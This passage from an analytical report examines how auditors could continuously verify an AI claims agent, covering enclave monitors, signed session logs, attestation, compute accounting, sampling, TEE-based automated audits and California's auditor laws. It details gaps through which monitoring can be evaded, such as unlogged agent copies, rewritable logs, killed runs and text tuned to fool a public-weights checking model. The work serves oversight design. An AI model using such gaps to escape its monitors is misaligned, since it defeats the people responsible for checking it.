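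In a further test of 100 cases, relevant to the altered letter drafter, the monitor stopped every forbidden system call that passed through it, but only 48% of those made from inside a tool. When Duddu and colleagues added restrictions in the operating system, the monitor and the restrictions together stopped every forbidden call. The hardware quote doesn't directly prove that these restrictions were installed, and Duddu and colleagues leave that proof for future work.

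All of this added less than 1% to the running time, beyond the overhead of using an enclave. Blocked work may be a bigger problem. The claims agent can't know which repairs to price until it has read the invoice, so an exact plan written beforehand couldn't contain the right inputs. The simulated tools return placeholders, so the tests provide little evidence of how often this would happen. Duddu and colleagues accept some loss of usefulness because they designed KNOX for trials rather than daily work. An insurer would need a looser rule, such as letting the agent use the estimator for any repair listed on the invoice, but this would provide less certainty than an exact match.

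### Session logs and session labels

An auditor or regulator may want to check a session without access to the insurer's systems. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026) proposes the Agentic Integrity Verification Standard, which packs the session log, a signature, the public key and a checking program into one file that anyone can verify offline. The proposal is an individual's Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and has not been adopted as a standard. The draft expires on 8 March 2027 and reports no experiment.

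The log's hash chain covers seven fields, including the session's identifier, the tool's name and the time, but leaves out the tool's inputs and outputs so that software can shorten or redact them. The chain would therefore still verify if somebody changed the recipient of an email or the amount of a settlement. The signature is optional, and without it anyone can rewrite the log and recalculate every hash. The draft's written procedure checks the log entries and the signature on a hash of the whole session, but it never recalculates that hash from the entries. A program that followed the procedure literally would accept a genuine signature next to a different log.

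A recipient shouldn't rely on the enclosed checking program either, because a dishonest sender could enclose one that always reports success. The draft offers a separate copy of the program. It also acknowledges that whoever controls the logging can invent a consistent session from the start, and recommends keeping the logging process separate from the agent.

Even a signed reference to a session may have no effect. In *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026), the software that hosts an agent signs each output. The signed record includes a label for what it covers, and one option is "per_session". But the prototype has no session identifiers and doesn't check the order of outputs within a session.

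Suppose the claims agent produces one recommendation for claim 4471 and another for claim 4472, and both records have this label. If someone files each under the other claim, both signatures remain valid and neither label is wrong. The verifier could detect the swap only if each record had its own session number and position to compare with the opening record. Liu and Yu say that a deployment has to add these fields before it can claim protection against such swaps.

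Their experiments test other properties, mainly whether a record correctly shows which agent passed work to which. The verifier rejected all 27,000 records that they altered. They then ran 30 live tasks in each of three set-ups, in which one agent passed work to another and a small language model wrote the answer. Every signed task passed. Tasks took 813 milliseconds on average with signatures from both agents' hosts, compared with 771 without any evidence. In a separate test on three Amazon servers, all 1,000 valid records passed.

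Both signatures matter when agents belong to different firms. When the insurer's agent sends jobs to a garage network's agent, a thief with the network's key could falsely claim that the insurer had ordered other work. Designs with only the network's signature accepted such a claim, while the one that also required the insurer's signature rejected it. Each record also includes the number of records the full path should contain, so the verifier can detect a missing one. These checks would not reveal a session for which nobody produced a record.

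The proposals differ most clearly in how they would treat the email tool that the engineer added at 10:12.

| Proposal | What it binds | Evidence | Would it catch the email tool? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurtz and Krawiecka | Tools and data to a task | Concept | Depends on how the insurer enforces it |
| Salfeld-Nebgen | Signed preconditions to one action | Proof of concept, no measurements | Only if sending email is a designated action |
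| Sokolov | An outcome to a machine's state | Emulated chip, synthetic record | Only if the software measures the tool list |
| Duddu and colleagues | Every step to a plan and a quote | Real enclaves, simulated tools | Yes, when the agent calls it |
| Stone | Log entries to one another | Individual Internet-Draft | The log names it, if the recorder sees the call |
| Liu and Yu | Outputs to a host; jobs to the agents that ordered them | Working prototype, local and cloud tests | No |

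### Sessions and copies that leave no record

Completeness means that the evidence covers every relevant system, session and action. A chain with a closing record can show that nobody removed an entry from one session, but not that the insurer recorded every session. It also can't rule out a second claims agent on another server with an email tool and no recorder.

Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, explain why stronger checks on known agents don't help find unknown ones. An identity check applies to an agent that presents itself, a permission check to one that requests permission, and a log to one that acts through the logged route. All three miss an agent that does none of these things, and ungoverned agents are the least likely to do them. Oswal and Cadeddu suggest comparing several sources, such as program code, running software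 and issued credentials. A program that holds a credential but appears in nobody's code deserves investigation.

The same problem affects exported records. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that individually valid records may not be the whole set, so an export must state the period it covers and whether any records are missing. If the software can't determine whether any are missing, it should answer "incomplete". Their own system originally did the opposite, and they corrected it. They describe a system built by their company, Aurite AI, and give design arguments but no evaluation.

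An operator could also exploit crashes. In KNOX, if the process crashes or someone kills it, the unfinished run disappears together with its evidence. An insurer that disliked a recommendation could kill the process, try again and keep only the run it preferred. The auditor's verifier should therefore receive the opening record before the agent starts work. If the verifier then has 412 opening records and 409 closing records for a week, someone has to explain the three runs without closing records.

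Opening records can't account for a copy that never contacts the verifier. The insurer could make such a copy less useful by having its claims database and payment system refuse any program without a credential from a current session. The copy would then have no direct access to claims or money, but if someone exported the claims files to another server, it could use them there.

### Compute accounting and registration

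Compute accounting compares the work that machines did with the work their owner reported, to find hidden use. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* includes it in a proposed system for verifying treaties between rival states. The paper is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and nobody has built the system.

In Cankaya's design, devices called network taps copy all the traffic that enters or leaves a group of AI servers. The taps send the inspector only hashes of this traffic, while the owner keeps the data. The inspector can later pick some hashes at random and demand the matching data. Computers trusted by each side would then repeat the claimed work inside a sealed facility and check that the results agree. Because the taps record all the traffic, the owner can't leave sessions out. Software would also compare the servers'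 use of memory and computing power with the number of tokens they reportedly produced.

Measuring capacity alone can't rule out use of an uncertified copy of the claims agent, because the agent needs so little of the GPU's time. At 20,000 claims a year, the agent handles about 80 each working day. If each recommendation is 500 tokens long, that makes 40,000 tokens, which a GPU producing 200 tokens a second can write in 200 seconds of an eight-hour day. Reading the claim files takes time as well, but still leaves most of the day free. The insurer could process every claim a second time with an uncertified copy, and the GPU would still be idle for most of the day. The accountant would need evidence that the GPU was idle the rest of the time, such as a record of all traffic.

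Cankaya suggests another way to rule out hidden work, which is to fill a machine's spare memory with random data and ask for randomly chosen pieces of it by a deadline. If the data takes up all the space, there is no room for a second model. Wiping the working memory of a group of servers this way would take tens of minutes, or hours if they also have built-in drives.

All these methods apply to known machines under physical guard. Cankaya hopes to keep the cost below 10% of the monitored hardware's price, and ideally below 1%. That may be reasonable for a treaty between governments, but no insurance auditor can guard every data centre where somebody might rent a GPU. For the claims agent, these methods are more realistic within a provider's own data centre, if the provider agrees.

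Registration would give inspectors an official list of systems to compare with what they find. Cankaya's example rules would require developers to report their models, and the software around them, to an independent body during and after training. Developers would submit hashes rather than the models themselves. No system could be used, even inside the company that made it, until it was on an approved list. The insurer could keep a smaller register of every AI system that can read claims, listing each one's model, tools and responsible manager.

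A register removes the excuse that nobody knew a copy needed approval, although it doesn't reveal unregistered copies by itself. It also makes other evidence easier to interpret. If the database log shows six programs reading claims and the register lists five, the auditor knows to ask about the sixth.

### Checking a random sample of sessions

Checking every session in full may cost too much, so the auditor can check some at random. Suppose each session has a 1% chance of selection, and 300 sessions in a year departed from the certified configuration. The chance of catching at least one is

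1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

If an auditor checks about 200 of a year's 20,000 sessions at random, and 300 of the 20,000 deviated, the chance of catching at least one deviation is 95%. If only 30 sessions deviated, the chance would be 26%, and the auditor would have to check 10% of sessions to raise it to 96%. These figures assume that the auditor recognises every deviation in the sessions checked. If the auditor misses half of them, the chance of catching at least one of the 300 falls from 95% to 78%.

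Cankaya uses the same arithmetic in reverse. If 1% of sessions deviate, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one deviating session, however many sessions there are. A large provider can therefore get useful evidence from fairly few checks. A mismatch may come from a hardware fault rather than cheating, so Cankaya proposes that both sides agree beforehand on how to investigate mismatches.

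Sampling works only if all the sessions are in the pool. If the insurer leaves out 270 of the 300 deviating sessions, the chance of catching one drops to 26%. If it leaves out all 300, the auditor will find no deviations all year. The insurer must also commit to its records before the auditor draws the sample, or it could alter the selected ones. Cankaya counts a missing or altered record as a failed check, so the owner can't pass by losing the records that show deviations.

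The auditor can check whether the insurer's session records are complete by sampling from a list that is harder to falsify, such as the bank's payment records. The auditor could use these to choose 200 of the year's 20,000 settled claims and ask the insurer for the session record behind each. If the agent handled 400 claims without a record, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. This would catch an uncertified copy that settles claims, but not one that only reads claimants' files.

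## Who should carry out continuous checks, and with what access?

Whoever draws that sample of settled claims needs the bank's records as well as the insurer's. Somebody also has to run the tests, read the alerts, decide whether a change is material and suspend the certificate. The insurer could do much of this itself, or leave it to an outside auditor, evaluators who work in its offices, or a public body.

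### Four ways to divide the work

Two signing keys matter here. The evidence key signs the result of each check, for example that the tool list matched at 14:00. The status key signs the certificate's current status, such as "valid" or "suspended". Whoever holds the evidence key can sign a false result. (The attestation key inside a chip is separate, because nobody at the insurer can read it.)

| Arrangement | Evidence key | Who sees a change first | Who can suspend the certificate |
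|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer checks itself; auditor samples the records | Insurer | Insurer | Auditor, after learning of the change |
| Auditor receives live evidence | Auditor, or a device the insurer can't alter | Auditor and insurer together, for the parts the feed covers | Auditor, the same day |
| Evaluators work inside the company | Evaluators' own organisation | Insurer's engineers, though evaluators may hear of plans earlier | Evaluators' organisation |
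| Public body checks | Public body, for its own tests | Usually the insurer | Public body, if the law gives it that power |

On 3 June, a database administrator mistakenly gave the claims agent write access. If the insurer checks itself, its monthly dummy-record test finds the access on 20 June. An honest insurer tells the auditor that day, but a dishonest one can withdraw the access and sign a clean result. The auditor will discover this only by comparing the insurer's records with evidence the insurer doesn't control. Self-checking is cheap and exposes little data to outsiders, but it depends heavily on the insurer's honesty.

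With live evidence, the auditor could see the new permission within the hour if the feed includes the database's own permissions. But someone at the auditor's office would have to read alerts at weekends, and claimants' data could leak from one more place.

An evaluator in the insurer's offices might hear about the reorganisation in May and ask which accounts it would affect, before anything went wrong. But a few evaluators can't follow every change, and they rely on the engineers to tell them what is happening.

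A public body would probably be the last to hear of the write access, through a report or a complaint. The public body's main advantage is that the insurer can't dismiss it. It can also record suspensions across many auditors, and so notice if a firm moves from a strict auditor to a lenient one.

An insurer can combine these arrangements. A sensible start is for the insurer to run the checks and for the auditor to receive the results at the same time, with neither able to alter them afterwards. Only the top two AI Assurance Levels would include continuous monitoring by outsiders, so most current audits are closer to the first row of the table.

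### Auditor in a box

To check live evidence, an auditor may need to see data that the insurer has no right to share. *Auditor in a box* (2026), a prototype with published code, tries to solve this by having a language model examine the data instead. The model runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), and only an answer in an agreed form leaves the TEE.

1. The two parties write a plan that specifies the inputs, every processing step and the outputs. A step is either a piece of code or an instruction to a named language model. Both parties sign the plan.
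2. They use remote attestation to confirm that the TEE is running the published software.
3. Each party encrypts its private data with the TEE's public key and sends it in.
4. The TEE carries out the plan and gives each party only the outputs that the plan assigns to it.

Neither party can change the plan without the other's signature. Secure multi-party computation can also produce a joint result from private data without a trusted execution environment, but it is often too slow and requires an exact formal specification of the task. A language model can work from a question in ordinary English, such as whether a letter reveals somebody else's medical condition, but it can answer incorrectly.

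The prototype's designers describe how a recurring audit of an AI company might work. An evaluator, perhaps from METR, first visits the company with access to its data and part of its code, and decides which questions to ask, such as whether the company used certain personal data in training or whether it trains on its model's written reasoning. The evaluator then turns the question into an automated check that runs in the TEE and returns a very short answer, such as one yes or no a week.

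That answer applies only to the data that reaches the TEE. The company could do the forbidden training on other machines and the weekly answer would still be "no", which is the completeness problem again. The designers therefore distinguish a positive commitment, that the monitored process follows the rule, from a negative one, that the company isn't breaking the rule somewhere else. The automated check supports the positive commitment. Checking the negative one takes a person, and the evaluator's visit helps because the evaluator could look around the whole system.

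The evidence from a visit also goes out of date, so the evaluator has to return periodically. On each visit, the evaluator confirms that the checks are still connected to the production systems and looks for new questions. For the claims agent, the evaluator might trace how letters reach claimants. If the insurer had started sending some letters through a messaging app since the last visit, a check connected only to the mailing system would have missed them.

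The model will also raise false alarms. Suppose it reports that a letter to one claimant reveals another claimant's injury, but the two were in the same car and the recipient had described the injury on her own claim form. The insurer has a fixed period to appeal. It can supply more context, such as the claim form, or propose a better question of the same kind. The model then judges the appeal inside the TEE under instructions that both parties signed. A public ledger records rejected queries and every appeal, with a summary of a few words if the appeal succeeds, so the public can see if someone kept rewording an appeal until it worked.

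The designers seem too optimistic in believing that this process can resolve almost any dispute. They reason that a wrongly accused party has evidence that clears it and a guilty party doesn't. But an innocent insurer may have deleted the record it needs, and a guilty one may invent a claim form, since the TEE can't verify that a document is genuine.

Another weakness is that the model's weights are public, so that both parties can inspect it. A dishonest party can therefore practise on its own copy until it finds text that reliably fools the model. The TEE hardware may also have flaws, and some questions require knowledge that the model doesn't have, such as how a company's scheduling software shares out its computing power. The prototype runs its example plans from start to finish in a real TEE, but its designers call it basic and are still looking for people to use it.

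### What narrow outputs protect and what they hide

Ordinary code can restrict the TEE's output to a one-bit answer, yes or no. At one answer a week, at most 52 bits leave the TEE in a year, even if somebody has completely fooled the model. A claimant's file of 100 kilobytes contains 800,000 bits, so copying it out this way would take more than 15,000 years. The same limit protects trade secrets. Without reading the system prompt, the auditor could learn whether it contains an instruction to keep settlements low.

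Even a one-bit answer can reveal whether a named claimant has cancer, so the plan has to limit the questions as well as the length of the answers. In one of the prototype's example plans, the model first compares each proposed question with a published policy, and nothing runs if the question falls outside it. A fixed program then searches the result for personal details and withholds results that concern too few people.

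A narrow output can also be nearly useless to the auditor. Suppose the agreed question is whether any letter that week revealed another claimant's details. At 20,000 letters a year, the agent writes about 385 a week. If the model wrongly flags 1% of harmless letters, the chance of at least one false flag in a week is

1 − 0.99³⁸⁵ ≈ 98%.

The auditor would receive a "yes" almost every week, whether or not the agent had disclosed anything, and the insurer would have about 200 false flags a year to appeal. Those appeals would take a lot of work, which weakens the designers' argument that a good appeals process lets them make the model more sensitive. With a false-flag rate of 0.01%, the chance of a false "yes" in a given week falls to about 4%, and a "yes" becomes worth investigating.

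Asking only whether a rate is below a threshold reduces the false alarms but hides trends. If the question is whether the agent's error rate is below 3%, the answer is yes both at 2.0% in March and at 2.9% in August. Reporting the rate to the nearest tenth of a percentage point takes only ten bits, so the parties could let the auditor see the rise without revealing much more.

A wider output doesn't help with questions that nobody thought to ask. If the agent recommends too little for claims written in poor English, a check for disclosures won't show it, but an auditor who spent an afternoon reading 50 claims and their recommendations might notice.

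### Evaluators inside the company

People who work inside a company can investigate anything odd without first negotiating a new plan. METR has already placed a red-teamer (a tester who looks for ways to make systems misbehave or to get around safeguards) inside Anthropic.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to make such arrangements more general. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded outside evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, and Anthropic committed to them unilaterally. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. Both promises are voluntary, and it is unclear how far either company has carried them out. METR's red-teamer is a useful precedent but doesn't show whether the companies have kept these promises. Outsiders could judge progress more easily if each company published who the evaluators are, which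 systems they can access, and whether the company may edit or delay their findings.

An insurer with one claims agent would hardly need a full-time evaluator. It would get much of the benefit from an evaluator who worked a few days each quarter and was free to read letters and talk to claims handlers.

### California's auditor laws

On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 must first register with the state's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit assesses controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. The audit behind the claims agent's certificate would probably not be covered if it tested the agent only against the auditor's own published criteria.

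To register, auditors describe their services, the standards they apply and the basis for any claims about the reliability of their methods. Registration isn't a test of competence, and the agency publishes this information with a statement that it isn't endorsing the auditors.

The law's independence rules are more demanding:

- An auditor may not have a financial, business or employment interest in the client that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, apart from a reasonable fee.
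- It may not audit a system, process or control that it helped to design, build or operate.
- It may not assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit as the client's employee in the previous 12 months.
- Nobody may seek or accept a job with the client while taking part in the audit.

Licensed accountants can generally meet these requirements by following their own profession's rules.

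Continuous auditing changes the effect of some of these rules. If the auditor builds and runs the insurer's monitoring software, it can't then audit whether that monitoring works, so the insurer has to run the software itself or hire another firm to check it. The rule on job offers would apply for as long as the continuous audit lasts. It is weak for an annual audit because the final law dropped a provision in an earlier version of the bill that barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after the audit.

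The other law, whose enacted text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates a voluntary higher status for auditors. The agency can designate an auditor as an independent verification organisation (IVO) if the auditor has shown expertise in assessing AI risks. An IVO must be free of the client's control. It may charge market rates, but the fee may not depend on the result. No company has to hire an IVO. If somebody sues a company over harm from its AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case.

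Neither law requires an auditor to monitor a system after the audit, or sets out how to withdraw a favourable result. The state can act only against the auditor. It can remove a registered auditor from the registry, and it must develop procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's designation. Those procedures must take into account conflicts of interest, false statements and poor cybersecurity, among other grounds. The laws don't cover what happens to reports an auditor signed before the state acted against it. Under AB 1405, an auditor must correct its own registry entry within 90 days of a material change, but it doesn't have to correct a report when the audited system changes.

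AB 1405 requires the audit report to state the audit's limitations, including any material gaps in the auditor's access. But the auditor doesn't have to give the report to anyone but the client, so customers may not see those limitations unless the client shares them.

SB 813 was originally much closer to live certification. In an early version, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), private organisations would have certified AI models and decertified those that failed their requirements. In a lawsuit over injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care if its model was certified at the time, unless the plaintiff could show otherwise. An out-of-date certificate would have given the developer the same protection until somebody withdrew it, so the scheme would have needed prompt decertification to work fairly. Legislators dropped both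 the certification scheme and the presumption.

On 18 September, Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which speeds up both laws. The agency must now publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027, eight months earlier than SB 813 requires, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. That summary and Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) both report that the registry is due by 1 December 2027, although the Mondaq summary gives 1 May in one place. The order asked officials and outside experts to report by 16 November on whether the law should require the largest developers to have IVOs on site, but it doesn't itself place any auditor inside a company.

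According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the resulting state report recommends requiring ongoing assessments by licensed verifiers, who would have sufficient access to the models and give regulators their unredacted findings. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state could revoke the licences of verifiers who lacked independence or expertise. The recommendations would become binding only if the legislature passed them, and members could not introduce new bills until 7 December.

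### The dispute over licensed private regulators

One of the four experts who advised California on that report, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, has argued for a licensing system for years. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, start from two problems. Governments struggle to turn their goals into technical rules for AI quickly enough. If they leave the rules to industry bodies instead, private experts end up making choices about values that elected officials should make, such as how much risk to accept in return for greater efficiency. (Hadfield's co-author, Jack Clark, works at Anthropic, a company that such a system would regulate.)

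Hadfield and Clark propose that the government set the required outcome, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, and license private regulators to achieve it. Companies must buy the services of one of these regulators, and the government audits whether the regulators deliver the outcome. The regulators compete, which Hadfield and Clark expect to produce better methods than the public sector would develop. In one of their examples, a private regulator requires banks to let its software sample their transactions automatically and regularly. For the claims agent, the government might set a maximum difference in error rates between groups of claimants, and the regulator would work out how to measure it every week. Hadfield and Clark say their model won't suit every situation.

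The policy analyst Keller Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, thinks competition would have the opposite effect. Scholl expects AI verifiers to meet the minimum standard and compete on speed and cost. Scholl mainly criticizes a similar proposal from Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom, under which developers could opt in and gain some protection from lawsuits. Credit rating agencies faced similar competition before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate packages of loans. If one agency refused the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. The agencies had government approval too, but any penalty for bad ratings was years away and too small to threaten them, whereas a strict agency would have lost business at once.

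Customers might not correct this. Someone buying a building wants strict fire rules because they could lose the building, but a company buying an AI system may be happy with a lenient verifier because other people bear part of the risk. In the insurer's case, most of the harm from a poor audit would fall on underpaid claimants, who don't choose the auditor.

Regulators could stop companies from shopping around by assigning verifiers at random. Scholl replies that this would also remove the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. This is the weakest step in Scholl's argument, because verifiers could compete for the state's approval instead of the developer's. California's experts suggest that the state consider assigning evaluations itself. The state could then give each verifier test systems with planted faults. If one verifier found 45 of 50 faults and another found 30, officials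 could send more work to the better one within months, without waiting for a disaster.

This would remove the incentive to please the developer, and bad verifiers would face consequences sooner. But planted faults test only for failures somebody has already imagined. Verifiers might also report faults everywhere to improve their scores, so officials would have to count false alarms too. The state would need considerable expertise, which Hadfield and Clark doubt it can build quickly, though a public body probably needs less expertise to run such a comparison than to audit every system itself. Scholl's objection remains strong where the developer chooses and pays its own verifier, as SB 813 allows.

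### How continuous access affects independence

Auditors can depend on their clients for access as well as money. CalMatters reports that Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. Continuous checking needs access every day, and a client can limit that access without openly refusing anything, for instance by taking a week to repair a broken feed or by leaving an evaluator out of a meeting.

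It also gives the auditor more to lose by reporting a bad result. Suppose the insurer pays $120,000 in advance for a yearly audit. The auditor then risks only next year's contract. If the insurer instead pays $10,000 a month for monitoring and cancels after a suspension in March, the auditor also loses $90,000 of this year's income. SB 813's ban on fees that depend on the result would not clearly prevent this, because the insurer could cancel even if the contract doesn't mention results.

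Frequent contact also gives auditors more chances to be lenient. A continuous auditor makes a decision about every alert, rather than one main decision a year, and each decision to treat a change as immaterial may look reasonable by itself. An evaluator who has spent a year in the same office may also accept explanations that a stranger would question.

Continuous evidence can also protect the auditor if the parties agree on the rules beforehand. If their contract automatically suspends a finding when a defined trigger occurs, the auditor doesn't have to choose between pleasing the client and keeping the certificate accurate. The contract could also make the certificate lapse if evidence stops arriving for 24 hours, so the insurer couldn't cut off the auditor and keep the certificate. It could set a minimum fee for the year and require that a copy of every alert go to someone the insurer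 doesn't pay, such as a regulator. The insurer might still hire a more lenient auditor and start again, so any new auditor should have to read the previous one's alerts before signing.
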